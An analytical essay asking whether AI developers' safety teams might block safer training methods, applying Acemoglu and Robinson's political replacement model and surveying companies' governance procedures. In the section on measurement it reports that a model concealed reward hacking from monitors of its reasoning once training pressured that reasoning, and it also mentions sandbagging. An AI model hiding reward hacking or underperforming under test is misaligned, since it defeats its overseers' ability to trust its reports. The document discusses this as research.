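# The political replacement effect and safety teams at AI developers: could incumbents block safer training methods?

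## How AI developers train models to be safe, and who decides

An AI developer's safety team works to make the company's models behave safely, or assesses whether they do. Such a team might hold back a safer training method because it would lose its position if the company adopted the method. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe this kind of incentive among rulers and call it the political replacement effect. The idea that it also operates inside AI companies is only a hypothesis, and testing it requires some knowledge of how developers train their models and who makes the decisions.

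### How training works

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting model has learned a great deal but has no consistent way of responding. It may answer a question or continue with five more questions, because both patterns occur in the text. It can also produce a recipe for a nerve agent as readily as a recipe for soup, because pretraining rewards accurate prediction whether or not the text is harmful.

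Post-training turns this raw model into an assistant. Engineers usually train it first on example conversations and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the disagreement over safety training is about where the score should come from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. People are far too slow to judge every answer in a training run, so engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices and score the assistant's answers. The known weakness is that the assistant learns to give answers that raters approve of, and raters sometimes approve of answers that are confident and wrong.

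A developer can also write down how its model should behave and train it to follow that document, for instance by having another model grade answers against it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. It covers how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts between them, respect users' freedom and behave safely, and OpenAI publishes it so that outsiders can inspect and dispute it. Anthropic's comparable document is its constitution. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, sets out a plan to have AI search the company's development logs for training processes or data that depart from the constitution.

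Developers can also filter the training data, removing certain documents, such as papers on making pathogens more transmissible, before the model trains on them. A model that never learned this material doesn't need to refuse to share it. But the filter may also remove useful biology, and it doesn't help when a user pastes a removed paper into the conversation.

Developers combine these methods. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe harms, lists training a model to refuse alongside data filtering, "unlearning" of dangerous knowledge and training against attacks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes safety post-training along with monitoring, account moderation and bug bounties. If developers add a new method while keeping the old one, the people who run the old one may lose very little and so have little reason to block the change.

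### What makes one method safer than another

One safety training method is safer than another if the models it produces do less harm in use, counting both frequency and severity, while being about as useful. Usefulness matters here because a model that refuses every request does no harm but is useless.

Even with that definition, two honest researchers can rank the same pair of methods differently, depending on which harm worries them more. OpenAI separates the harm a malicious user causes with a model's help from the harm a model causes by itself when it is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developer's intentions. Filtering virology out of the training data makes the model less useful to a would-be terrorist but has no obvious bearing on whether the model lies about its own work.

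Measurement is the bigger problem. Before releasing a model, developers test it with evaluations, which are sets of tasks, and red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, describes the company's routine automated tests as measuring proxies for risk. It treats the abilities drawn out of a model in any one attempt as a lower bound on what users will later get out of it. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

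Predicting how a model will behave is harder than testing what it can do, because behaviour depends on situations that testers may not have thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks, staff saw failures that the existing pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests predicts every behaviour. A model may also perform differently under test than in real conditions, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists among the capabilities it wants to study further.

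A training method can look successful to someone reading the model's reasoning even as the model's behavior gets worse. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google's staff re-examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, vocabulary related to reward hacking (earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task) fell by 61 percent, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks the model committed without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. These percentages come from one small run and may not carry over to a production model.

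Sometimes the standard used to measure models also changes. OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better than its best system of the previous May. It credited most of the gain to better alignment but said changes to the policy might account for part of it. When progress is this hard to measure, a safety team can sincerely doubt almost any new method, and a team with other motives could raise the same doubts.

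### Who takes part in a training run

The pretraining team chooses the training text and runs the largest computation, so any filtering of that text has to go through that team. The post-training team makes the product and has to satisfy many aims at once, including coding ability, tone, following instructions and safety. Alignment researchers invent and study methods for making a model do what its developer intends. Some of them are responsible for part of the post-training process, while others publish research and hope that someone will use it.

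Other teams test models and monitor their use. OpenAI created a dedicated Preparedness team in December 2023 under the first version of its framework, summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It also has platform safety teams, which write the usage policies, monitor models in production, act against violators and pass what they learn to the "upstream" safety teams (OpenAI, 2025). All these teams answer to executives, who allocate money and computing power, and a board oversees the executives.

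The term "safety team" covers several groups with different interests. A researcher whose technique is used in training has a reason to want the developer to keep using it. A tester has much less reason to want this, because any replacement will need testing too.

### Who proposes, tests, pays and signs off

On proposals, the companies' published rules are most explicit about who may change the rules themselves. At OpenAI, those people include the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, executive leadership and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The nearest thing to a formal channel for proposing methods is the panel's power to recommend stronger safeguards for a given release or longer-term investments for future models. Anthropic uses a public roadmap of safety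 goals, with plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, but Cheng pointed out that the current roadmap had no goal for alignment. Presumably any researcher at these companies can suggest a new method to a colleague, but whether it is taken up depends on informal influence.

AI developers produce most of the evidence on the safety of their own models. OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report for a release, covering how well each protection works and what risk remains, and its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and in some cases outside reviewers examine it. Google goes through repeated rounds of developing safeguards and assessing the remaining risk, and concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

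OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so that most releases need little new stress-testing. This is a sensible way to save work, but it unintentionally favours existing methods, because the evidence for a new method has to be gathered from scratch.

Testing a safety method takes computing power. A technique that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and finding out requires chips that could otherwise be used to train a product. Whoever allocates the chips therefore has a large influence on which methods are tested fairly. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for resourcing work on safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, must oversee whether the allocation is sufficient. Anthropic says it publishes its roadmap partly to force progress on safety work that is otherwise hard to "prioritize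 and resource", because such work requires sacrifices from other parts of the company and can conflict with commercial priorities. Neither company sets out a procedure for dividing computing power among competing safety methods, and Google does not name a budget holder in its short section on governance.

Executives make the final decisions. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes all of them, including the decision to accept any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group only advises. Leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and may decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

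Anthropic requires approval from both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects members of the board. The board and the Trust must themselves approve in one case, when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes. Among the three companies, the officer's signature comes closest to a safety veto, though one person holds it rather than a team. The policy's approval procedure does not cover a disagreement between the two signatories.

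Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without saying which body that is. It mentions a Responsibility and Safety Council elsewhere, in connection with robotics, but not in the framework's governance section.

On whether incumbents could block safer training methods, the main gap is that all these procedures apply to models and releases. Companies choose between post-training methods earlier, perhaps months earlier, and none of the three companies' decision rules assigns that choice to anyone or gives criteria for it. Google requires its review of remaining risk before external release and high-risk internal use, but expressly exempts further development. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for models at its highest capability threshold.

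Researchers whose method is rejected also have no obvious way to appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic both have channels for reporting policy breaches, but passing over a promising method isn't necessarily a breach. OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations. However, a method rejected in a planning meeting never reaches the group, so it doesn't appear in those records.

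### What a team can lose

Suppose a team runs a company's human-feedback training. It manages the raters, maintains the reward models and has built the tests that show the whole arrangement working. A colleague in pretraining then shows that better filtering gets most of the same protection for less money. (The case is invented, but nothing in it is exotic.)

Staff are the most visible thing the team could lose. Some of their skills carry over to the new method, but others, such as managing thousands of human raters, may not. Computing power is probably easier to take away than people, because executives can reassign chips in an afternoon. Without chips, the team can't produce the results that would justify getting them back.

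Standing is harder to measure. Executives and colleagues defer to people who understand the method in use, and defer to them less once the company switches to a different method. At OpenAI, standing could also include a seat on the Safety Advisory Group. Leadership reconsiders the group's membership every year and says it wants fresh perspectives as well as continuity.

A safety team's say in releases depends on all of this. The team is consulted about a launch largely because the launch relies on its safeguard, and someone has to vouch for that safeguard in the report to the decision-makers. If the safeguard is removed, the team may no longer be consulted, even though nobody has decided to exclude it. A team can also lose everything, since AI developers have dissolved safety teams outright.

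How much of this a team would lose depends on who runs the replacement. If the company assigns filtering to the same team, its members keep their posts, perhaps gain more, and have good reason to welcome the change. If the work goes to the pretraining team, the original team has a reason to find fault with filtering.

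## The Acemoglu–Robinson model of blocked innovation

A ruler can have a reason to reject an improvement, as can a team whose work may pass to colleagues. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) presents a small mathematical model of the ruler's case, intended to explain why some nineteenth-century governments kept out railways and factories that would have raised their own tax revenue.

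In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler may block an innovation because it can make the ruler easier to remove. The ruler also has two reasons to allow it. A ruler who taxes a share of output collects more when output rises, and people are less inclined to overthrow someone who has made them richer. Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to show when the risk of removal outweighs these two benefits.

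### Who moves, and when

The model has a group of citizens, an incumbent ruler and an endless supply of challengers who could replace the ruler. In each period the citizens produce output A, which depends on the country's technology. Acemoglu and Robinson use "technology" broadly, so A also rises when a country sets up courts that enforce property rights or repeals rules that prevent productive work. Any such innovation multiplies output by α, the gain from adoption, which is greater than 1. If α is 1.1, the country produces 10 percent more from then on.

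In the model, adopting an innovation costs nothing and everyone knows α. Because of these simplifications, a ruler in the model who rejects an innovation can't be doing so out of doubt about α or to save money.

The ruler's income comes from taxes. Citizens can always switch to informal work, which is less productive but untaxable, so the ruler gains nothing by taxing above some rate, τ. The ruler always charges τ, because citizens in the model don't punish past taxes. A ruler who loses power gets nothing from then on.

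Each period runs as follows:

1. The country starts with the output level A it has inherited.
2. The incumbent adopts the innovation or declines it.
3. Chance determines how costly it would be to replace the incumbent, and everyone sees the result.
4. The citizens keep the incumbent or replace them.
5. If there is a new ruler, that ruler decides whether to adopt the innovation.
6. Whoever is now in power sets the tax.

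The incumbent must decide whether to adopt an innovation before learning the cost of replacement, so adopting and declining are both risky. A new ruler decides after taking power, when nobody can remove them until the next period.

In the model, the cost of replacing the incumbent is a share of output, written z if the incumbent has declined the innovation and z′ if the incumbent has adopted it. A value of 0.2 means that changing rulers destroys a fifth of output. The cost can be negative, because keeping an incompetent ruler may do more damage than replacing them.

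Each cost follows a uniform distribution of width 1, so every value within half a unit of its average is equally likely. The average of z′ is μ, the incumbency advantage. The average of z is γμ, where γ is the erosion factor and is at least 1. With μ = 0.2 and γ = 2, for example, replacing the incumbent costs on average 20 percent of output after an innovation and 40 percent without one. A low μ represents strong competition, and at μ = 0 a challenger is on average as good as an incumbent who has innovated.

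Acemoglu and Robinson use "replacing" the ruler to cover revolutions and coups as well as elections. They report similar results for a version of the model in which citizens' preferences affect the likelihood of a change of ruler but don't determine it.

### How the citizens decide

The model is solved by working back from the last decisions. A new ruler chooses whether to adopt the innovation after taking power. More output then just means more tax revenue, so a new ruler always adopts.

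The citizens know this. Whatever the incumbent has done, they can get the innovation by bringing in someone new and bearing the replacement cost. If the incumbent has adopted the innovation, keeping them gives output αA and replacing them gives (α − z′)A, so the citizens replace them only if z′ is negative. If the incumbent has declined it, keeping them gives A and replacing them gives (α − z)A, so the citizens replace them whenever z is less than α − 1, that is, whenever the replacement cost is less than the gain from the innovation.

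These two rules give the ruler's chances of staying in power:

- after adopting: P[½ + μ]
- after declining: P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)]

The expressions in brackets can be less than 0 or greater than 1, but a probability can't, so the function P replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. It leaves other values unchanged.

Declining to innovate lowers the ruler's chance of staying in power by α − 1, because the citizens now have something to gain from a new ruler, but raises it by (γ − 1)μ, because the ruler keeps the full protection of the old arrangements. With α = 1.1, γ = 2 and μ = 0.2, the first effect is a loss of 0.1 and the second a gain of 0.2, so declining increases the chance from 0.7 to 0.8.

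### Why a planner would always innovate

Acemoglu and Robinson consider a planner who cares only about total output, now and later, and who can decide both whether to innovate and whether to replace rulers. Their Proposition 1 is that this planner always innovates, so any turmoil that innovation brings does not justify a ruler's refusal to innovate.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002), the working paper that preceded the article, gives the full proof, which compares what the planner gets when the incumbent adopts the innovation and when the incumbent declines. If the incumbent adopts, the planner gets αA, or more when z′ is negative, because replacing the incumbent is then an improvement. If the incumbent declines, the planner gets either A by keeping the incumbent or (α − z)A by installing a new ruler. The latter exceeds αA only when z is negative,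 and z is negative less often than z′ because incumbents are harder to remove when nothing has changed. Innovation therefore raises the country's output and makes a bad ruler easier to replace. The ruler refuses to innovate because it would weaken the ruler's position, but that weakening benefits everyone else.

The loss from a refusal can be large. With the numbers above (α = 1.1, γ = 2, μ = 0.2), output grows by an expected 14.5 percent over the period if the incumbent adopts the innovation and by 2 percent if the incumbent declines. The 2 percent comes entirely from the chance that the citizens replace the incumbent.

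The planner would use the same rule as the citizens to decide when to replace a ruler. As Acemoglu and Robinson point out, the incumbent's decision about the innovation is therefore the only source of inefficiency in the model.

### When the ruler blocks

The ruler multiplies the chance of staying in power by what power will be worth. Taxes are a fixed share of output, so the value of ruling is proportional to output, and an innovation multiplies it by α. The ruler therefore adopts if

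αP[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)].

This condition no longer contains the tax rate or the discount factor β, which measures how much the ruler cares about the next period compared with this one. The ruler's greed and patience therefore don't affect the decision.

When both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, P does nothing and the condition for blocking is α(½ + μ) < ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Collecting the terms in μ and dividing by μ gives

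γ > α + (3/2)(α − 1)/μ.

This condition is stricter than requiring that innovation endanger the ruler. For α = 1.1 and μ = 0.2, innovation reduces the ruler's chance of survival when γ is above 1.5, but the ruler blocks it only when γ is above 1.85. Between those values, the ruler knowingly accepts the added risk because the 10 percent increase in tax revenue outweighs it.

Acemoglu's teaching slides, *Political Economy of Institutions and Development, Lecture 1* (2026), describe the elite's choice as one between a poorer arrangement that lasts and one that is better today but ends their power from tomorrow. He calls this danger "political creative destruction". The slides place it within a broader framework, the subject of his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), in which technology and institutions together determine what each group in a society can obtain.

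Acemoglu and Robinson say there is no credible way to compensate rulers after they have lost power, even though the innovation creates more than the ruler stands to lose. The citizens could promise to keep any ruler who innovates, or to pay a generous pension. But once the innovation is in place and replacing the ruler turns out to be cheap, the citizens do better by breaking the promise, and the ruler can foresee this. Acemoglu and Robinson build this into the model by considering only equilibria in which behaviour depends on the current situation, not on past promises.

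The condition also doesn't depend on A, so becoming richer doesn't stop a country's rulers from blocking innovation. If one incumbent blocks, every later incumbent will too. A challenger who takes power adopts the innovation available at the time, becomes an incumbent, and blocks the next one, so the country advances only when it changes rulers.

### A worked example

The table varies the incumbency advantage for an innovation that raises output by 10 percent (α = 1.1), with an erosion factor of 2. The ruler adopts the innovation if the number in the third column is at least as large as the number in the fourth.

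| Incumbency advantage μ | Chance of staying after adopting | That chance times α | Chance of staying after declining | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | adopts |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 | adopts |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 | blocks |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 | blocks |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.045 | 1.00 | adopts |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | adopts |

A ruler with no incumbency advantage has no protection to preserve, and refusing the innovation only gives citizens a reason to replace the ruler. At μ = 0.1, the ruler is equally likely to stay in power with or without the innovation, and so adopts it for the extra revenue. At μ = 0.2, refusing it raises the ruler's chance of staying in power by 10 percentage points, which is worth slightly more to the ruler than the revenue.

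The ruler's incentive to block innovation is strongest at μ = 0.3, where declining guarantees staying in power and adopting carries a 20 percent chance of losing everything. Raising the incumbency advantage μ further only makes adopting safer, since a ruler who declines is already secure. By μ = 0.45 the risk of adopting has fallen to 5 percent, and the ruler accepts it. At μ = 0.5 and above, adopting carries no risk of removal because the citizens never gain by replacing a ruler who has innovated.

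With these numbers, the ruler blocks innovation when μ is between about 0.167 and 0.409. The lower limit comes from the inequality for γ, which becomes μ > 0.15/0.9. The upper limit is the value of μ at which 1.1 × (½ + μ) equals 1.

The inequality for γ gives the wrong answer if one ignores the cut-offs. At μ = 0.45 it requires only that γ exceed about 1.43 and so predicts blocking, but the ruler adopts. Before deriving the inequality, the 2006 article states, a little loosely, that blocking can happen only when both probabilities are between 0 and 1 and P therefore leaves them unchanged. But between μ = 0.3 and μ = 0.409 the ruler blocks even though P has already cut the chance of staying after declining down to 1. The working paper explains this part better, stating that once that chance reaches 1, further increases in μ make blocking less likely and eventually end it.

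Acemoglu and Robinson's general result (Proposition 2) is that a higher erosion factor always discourages innovation, while the effect of the incumbency advantage depends on its size. Rulers innovate when the advantage is very low or very high, and may block innovation when it is in between. In another draft, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) concluded that a country can develop either with strong competition for power or with an elite that feels secure.

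*Testing the political replacement effect* (Leonida, Maimone Ansaldo Patti and Navarra, 2013) looks for this pattern in economic reforms across 102 countries between 1980 and 2005, and reports that the results strongly support the theory. However, causes other than rulers' fear of removal could also produce a relationship of this shape between competition and reform.

A larger improvement also discourages blocking, because it increases the revenue the ruler would forgo and makes the citizens more willing to remove a ruler who refuses. If α is 1.3 and γ is still 2, the ruler never blocks, whatever the incumbency advantage. At μ = 0.2, adopting is now worth 0.91 and declining 0.60. With γ = 2, blocking never occurs once the innovation adds about 19 percent to output.

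Rulers may block again if the erosion is stronger. With α = 1.3, an erosion factor of about 3 is enough for some rulers to block. But if the innovation at least doubles output, no erosion factor will make a ruler block it. A ruler who adopts has at least an even chance of staying in power, and an even chance of twice the income is worth as much as the old income for certain. If the improvement is tiny, almost any erosion will lead a ruler with an intermediate incumbency advantage to block it. The model therefore predicts that rulers will mostly block modest improvements, which does the country the least harm each time.

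### Why innovation might weaken a ruler

In this model, a ruler blocks innovation only if γ is greater than 1. If innovation left the cost of replacing the ruler unchanged, it would make the ruler richer and safer, so the ruler would never block it. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that the assumption that γ exceeds 1 is essential, and they give three reasons to believe it, each with its own small model.

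One reason rulers block innovation is that it can enrich their rivals. The profits of a new technology often go to people outside the ruling group, such as nineteenth-century industrialists, and people with more economic power are more likely to win a contest for political power. In the formal version, a challenger receives a disproportionate share of the gains and spends all of it on the contest. The more the challenger spends, the lower the likely cost of replacing the ruler.

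Another is that innovation makes threats harder to locate. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has ten regions, two of which might rebel, and its ruler has a hundred battalions. As long as the economy doesn't change, the same two regions remain dangerous, and the ruler knows which they are and stations fifty battalions in each. An innovation creates new winners and losers. There are still two dangerous regions, but the ruler no longer knows which two. The best the ruler can do is put ten battalions in every region, so a rebellion would meet a fifth of the force it would have met before, and the ruler is more likely to fall.

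The remaining reason is that rulers come to power through selection. An incumbent has already beaten challengers, which suggests an unusually good fit with present conditions, perhaps because the ruler is skilled at managing a network of landowners. If innovation changes those conditions, the ruler's fit with the new ones is largely a matter of luck, as if the ruler had been drawn at random from all possible rulers. On average, that fit will be worse than the one that brought the ruler to power. Innovation would therefore tend to erode the incumbent's advantage even if it favoured no particular rival and caused no unrest.

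Acemoglu and Robinson show that each of these reasons can lower the cost of replacing the ruler after innovation, and they let γ stand for all of them without choosing among them. This keeps the mathematics short, but it means the model assumes the erosion and derives only its consequences. It can't be used to determine how large γ is in a particular country, or which innovations have a large one. For example, a technology whose profits go to the ruler's own allies might not enrich any rivals. As future work, Acemoglu and Robinson suggest deriving separate predictions for the different sources of fear.

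The results also depend on how γ enters the model. The average cost of replacement without innovation is γ times μ, so the protection that innovation destroys shrinks to zero as μ approaches zero. The finding that strong competition prevents blocking relies on this. If declining an innovation instead added 0.2 to the average cost of replacement, whatever the value of μ, then at μ = 0 and α = 1.1 the ruler would get 0.60 from declining and 0.55 from adopting, and would therefore block.

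A ruler with such a bonus doesn't seem to face strong competition, since the old arrangements give them a clear advantage over challengers. The claim that competition prevents blocking is therefore more demanding than it first sounds, because it requires challengers to be strong under the existing arrangements and not just after the change.

### Rents and human capital

In the basic model, the only benefit of power is tax revenue, which innovation increases. Real rulers also have benefits that innovation doesn't increase, such as income from land worked by serfs. Acemoglu and Robinson add a rent R of this kind, which the ruler collects in every period in power. They also multiply output by h, the human capital of the workforce (roughly, its education and skills), so the ruler's income in each period is τAh + R.

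Citizens don't receive the rent R, so it doesn't change their decisions or the ruler's chances of staying in power, which are s₁ after adopting and s₀ after declining. Innovation multiplies the ruler's future tax income by α but leaves the rent unchanged, so adopting affects the rent only through the ruler's chance of continuing to collect it. When declining is safer, the rent therefore favours declining. This is the main part of Proposition 3, which states that a higher rent makes the ruler more likely to block. Higher human capital has the opposite effect, because a more skilled workforce gets more out of new technology, which makes tax revenue more important relative to the rent.

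Unlike before, the level of development now matters. A ruler who is safer declining but would adopt if there were no rent does so only once A has reached a threshold:

A* = (s₀ − s₁)/(αs₁ − s₀) × (1 − βαs₁)/(1 − βs₁) × R/(τh).

The threshold rises in proportion to R and falls in proportion to h. It also depends on patience, through β, although patience made no difference in the basic model.

With α = 1.1 and γ = 2 as before, and with μ = 0.15 and β = 0.9, the ruler's chance of staying in power is 0.65 after adopting and 0.70 after declining. With no rent the ruler adopts, since 1.1 × 0.65 is 0.715, which is more than 0.70. The margin is narrow, however, and the formula implies that the ruler blocks if the rent exceeds about 35 percent of tax revenue. A ruler may therefore block even if most of their income comes from taxes on the modern economy.

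The result depends on the rent R staying fixed while the economy grows. If R rose in proportion to A, it would behave exactly like tax revenue and would not affect the decision. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by noting that the rents they have in mind come from pre-industrial production.

Economic growth can now end blocking. Some incumbents lose power even while they are blocking, and each new ruler adopts an innovation, so A gradually increases. Once A passes the threshold, incumbents stop blocking permanently. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this may take a very long time, and in some countries it never happens. At μ = 0.2 in the worked example, growth cannot end blocking, because the ruler blocks even with no rent at all (0.77 is less than 0.80).

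In the model, more education makes blocking less likely, since doubling h halves the threshold. But the model treats h as given, and rulers influence how much schooling people get. Acemoglu and Robinson note that educated people may also find it easier to organise against a ruler. If so, a ruler has the same reason to block schools as to block railways.

*Political Economy of Institutions and Development, Lecture 2* (Acemoglu 2026) obtains a related result from a different model, in which an elite taxes a middle class that becomes more likely to gain power as it grows richer. The elite sets the tax above the rate that would raise the most revenue, giving up income to keep the middle class poor. The tax rises with the elite's rents from natural resources and with the state's ability to collect taxes, because both make power more valuable. So the link between high rents and harmful policy doesn't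 depend on how the 2006 model represents innovation.

### External threats

A ruler may also lose power to a foreign army, and a country that refuses new technology is easier to invade. Acemoglu and Robinson add a single, unexpected threat of invasion to the model without rents. A ruler whose country is invaded gets nothing from then on, just like a ruler the citizens remove.

Two numbers describe the threat. One, φ, is its severity, and the other, δ, is the invader's technology relative to the home country's technology before any innovation. The invader succeeds if a random shock, multiplied by φ and by the invader's technology, exceeds the home country's output. The shock is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The ruler therefore escapes invasion with probability P[α/(φδ)] after adopting and P[1/(φδ)] after declining. Since the ruler has to survive both the citizens and the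 invader, the condition for adopting becomes

αP[½ + μ]P[α/(φδ)] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)]P[1/(φδ)].

The ruler in the earlier example blocked the innovation at μ = 0.2 because adopting was worth 0.77 and declining 0.80. If φδ is 1.25, the chance of escaping invasion is 0.88 with the innovation and 0.80 without it. Adopting is then worth 0.77 × 0.88, or about 0.68, and declining is worth 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64. The ruler now adopts, because the threat of invasion reduces the value of declining more than the value of adopting.

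By Proposition 4, rulers are less likely to block innovation when the external threat is severe and when the invader is more advanced. The ruler at μ = 0.2 stops blocking once φδ exceeds about 1.04, which corresponds to only a 4 percent chance of invasion for a country that doesn't innovate.

However, the effect has a limit that isn't stated in the proposition. When φδ is greater than α, the innovating country's chance of escape is exactly α times the other country's chance. A stronger invader then reduces both chances in the same proportion and gives the ruler no further reason to innovate. In the worked example, even an overwhelming threat only narrows the range of μ in which the ruler blocks, from 0.167–0.409 to about 0.26–0.33. A ruler at μ = 0.3 still blocks, because blocking makes the ruler completely safe from the citizens, and a 10 percent improvement in technology doesn't give enough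 protection from the invader to make up for losing that safety.

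## Losing power, losing income and the historical evidence

People often oppose a new technology because they expect it to reduce their income, whether or not it threatens anyone's hold on power. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the fear of losing power is the more serious obstacle, and they use this to explain why industry spread unevenly in the nineteenth century. Their argument holds under narrower conditions than they suggest. The historical cases are decent evidence that some rulers feared removal, but much weaker evidence for their model's predictions about which rulers block new technology.

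### A monopolist's old profits

Acemoglu and Robinson compare the political replacement effect to an effect economists already knew from studying firms. Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what a cost-cutting invention is worth to a monopolist safe from competition with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose the monopolist expects total profits of 10 without the invention and 15 with it. The monopolist gains only 5, because the new profits replace the old ones. The outside inventor has no old profits to lose and, if the invention cuts costs drastically, can collect the full 15 in royalties. If the research costs 8, only the outsider does it. With a smaller invention the outsider collects less, but Arrow proved that this is still more than the monopolist would gain.

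The ranking doesn't always hold. *Product Innovation Incentives* notes that Arrow's monopolist has no fear that a rival will invent first, and shows that the ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product instead of a cheaper process.

Even where Arrow's result holds, the monopolist has no reason to block an invention. If an invention is free and brings in an extra 5, the monopolist gains by adopting it. The ruler in the political model, however, may reject an innovation even when it is free.

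### Vested interests and the power to tax

In theories of vested interests, people do have a reason to obstruct new technology. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, Simon Kuznets brought the idea into the study of economic development in 1968, and Mancur Olson and Joel Mokyr later developed it at length. Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull then built formal models of it, as did Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott. In Krusell and Ríos-Rull's model, older people have a stake in the old technology and vote against the new one, which spreads only when the young become a majority.

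Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, raise two objections to the view that groups block new technology to protect their income. First, people who lose income have seldom managed to stop a major economic change. The Luddites, skilled weavers put out of work by machines, tried and failed. Second, a group with enough power to keep a technology out should also have enough power to let it in and tax the proceeds. A group that is sure of keeping its power therefore has no need to block the technology, so the groups with both the ability and a reason to block it are those that have power and fear losing it.

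*Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) gives historical examples on the other side. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed the arrival of printing in the city by 20 years. In 1561 the city council of Nuremberg, influenced by the metal turners' guild, acted against a coppersmith who had invented a better lathe. These guilds didn't rule their cities, but they could influence the people who did. They didn't stop printing or lathes in the long run, though a 20-year delay is still a loss.

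The argument about taxes rests on a small model, simpler than the one from 2006. A monopolist who also rules the country can pay a cost C to keep out a rival with better technology. A ruler who blocks the rival keeps the monopoly profit M, even after losing power. A ruler who admits the rival loses M but can tax the rival's sales, which brings in T for as long as the ruler stays in power. Power also brings a rent R, in this case a tax on citizens. The chance of staying in power is q after blocking and s after admitting the rival, and s is no higher than q. The ruler blocks if

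(q − s)R + M − sT > C.

With M = 10, T = 12, R = 20 and C = 1, the left side is −2 if the ruler is certain to stay in power either way, so the ruler admits the rival and collects the tax. If admitting the rival cuts the chance of staying in power from 1 to 0.8, the left side rises to 4.4 and the ruler blocks the rival.

The argument so far is the one Acemoglu and Robinson intend, but the same inequality also allows blocking in two situations where innovation doesn't weaken the ruler. The first is when the new technology is only modestly better than the old. With T = 8 and power still certain, the left side is 2 and the ruler blocks purely to protect profits. A sales tax can't capture all of the rival's gains, because a higher rate reduces sales, so T exceeds M only if the new technology is sufficiently better. The second is when the ruler is insecure with or without the innovation. If T is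 12 again and the ruler has an even chance of losing power either way, q and s are both 0.5. The left side is then 4, and the ruler blocks because losing power would end the tax revenue but not the profits. Acemoglu and Robinson describe blocking as a response to innovation that threatens the ruler's power, and they write this condition as s < 1, which also covers rulers who are insecure for reasons unrelated to the innovation.

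Loss of power therefore matters more than loss of income when the improvement is large and the ruler can tax it well. Acemoglu and Robinson consider whether limits on taxation might explain blocking, but argue that a group strong enough to block an improvement could probably lobby for compensation afterwards. This is plausible, but they don't demonstrate it.

Income and power are also hard to separate in practice. In *Economics versus Politics*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2013) use trade unions as an example. People join unions partly for the higher wages, and unions with many members can found and fund political parties. If a reform ends the wage advantage, unions will lose members and, after a while, political influence. A union leader who fights such a reform may be protecting income, power or both. In a later restatement, *Rents and Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) write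 that elites choose inefficient institutions both to create rents and to strengthen their own hold on power.

### Why nobody can buy the ruler out

If railways would add 100 to a country's income and cost its ruler 30, the citizens could pay the ruler 40 to allow them and everyone would be better off. According to the Coase theorem, bargains like this lead to the efficient outcome whoever holds the property rights, as long as those rights are clear and bargaining is costless. The political Coase theorem extends this to governments, so a society should end up with roughly the best available policies whoever is in power.

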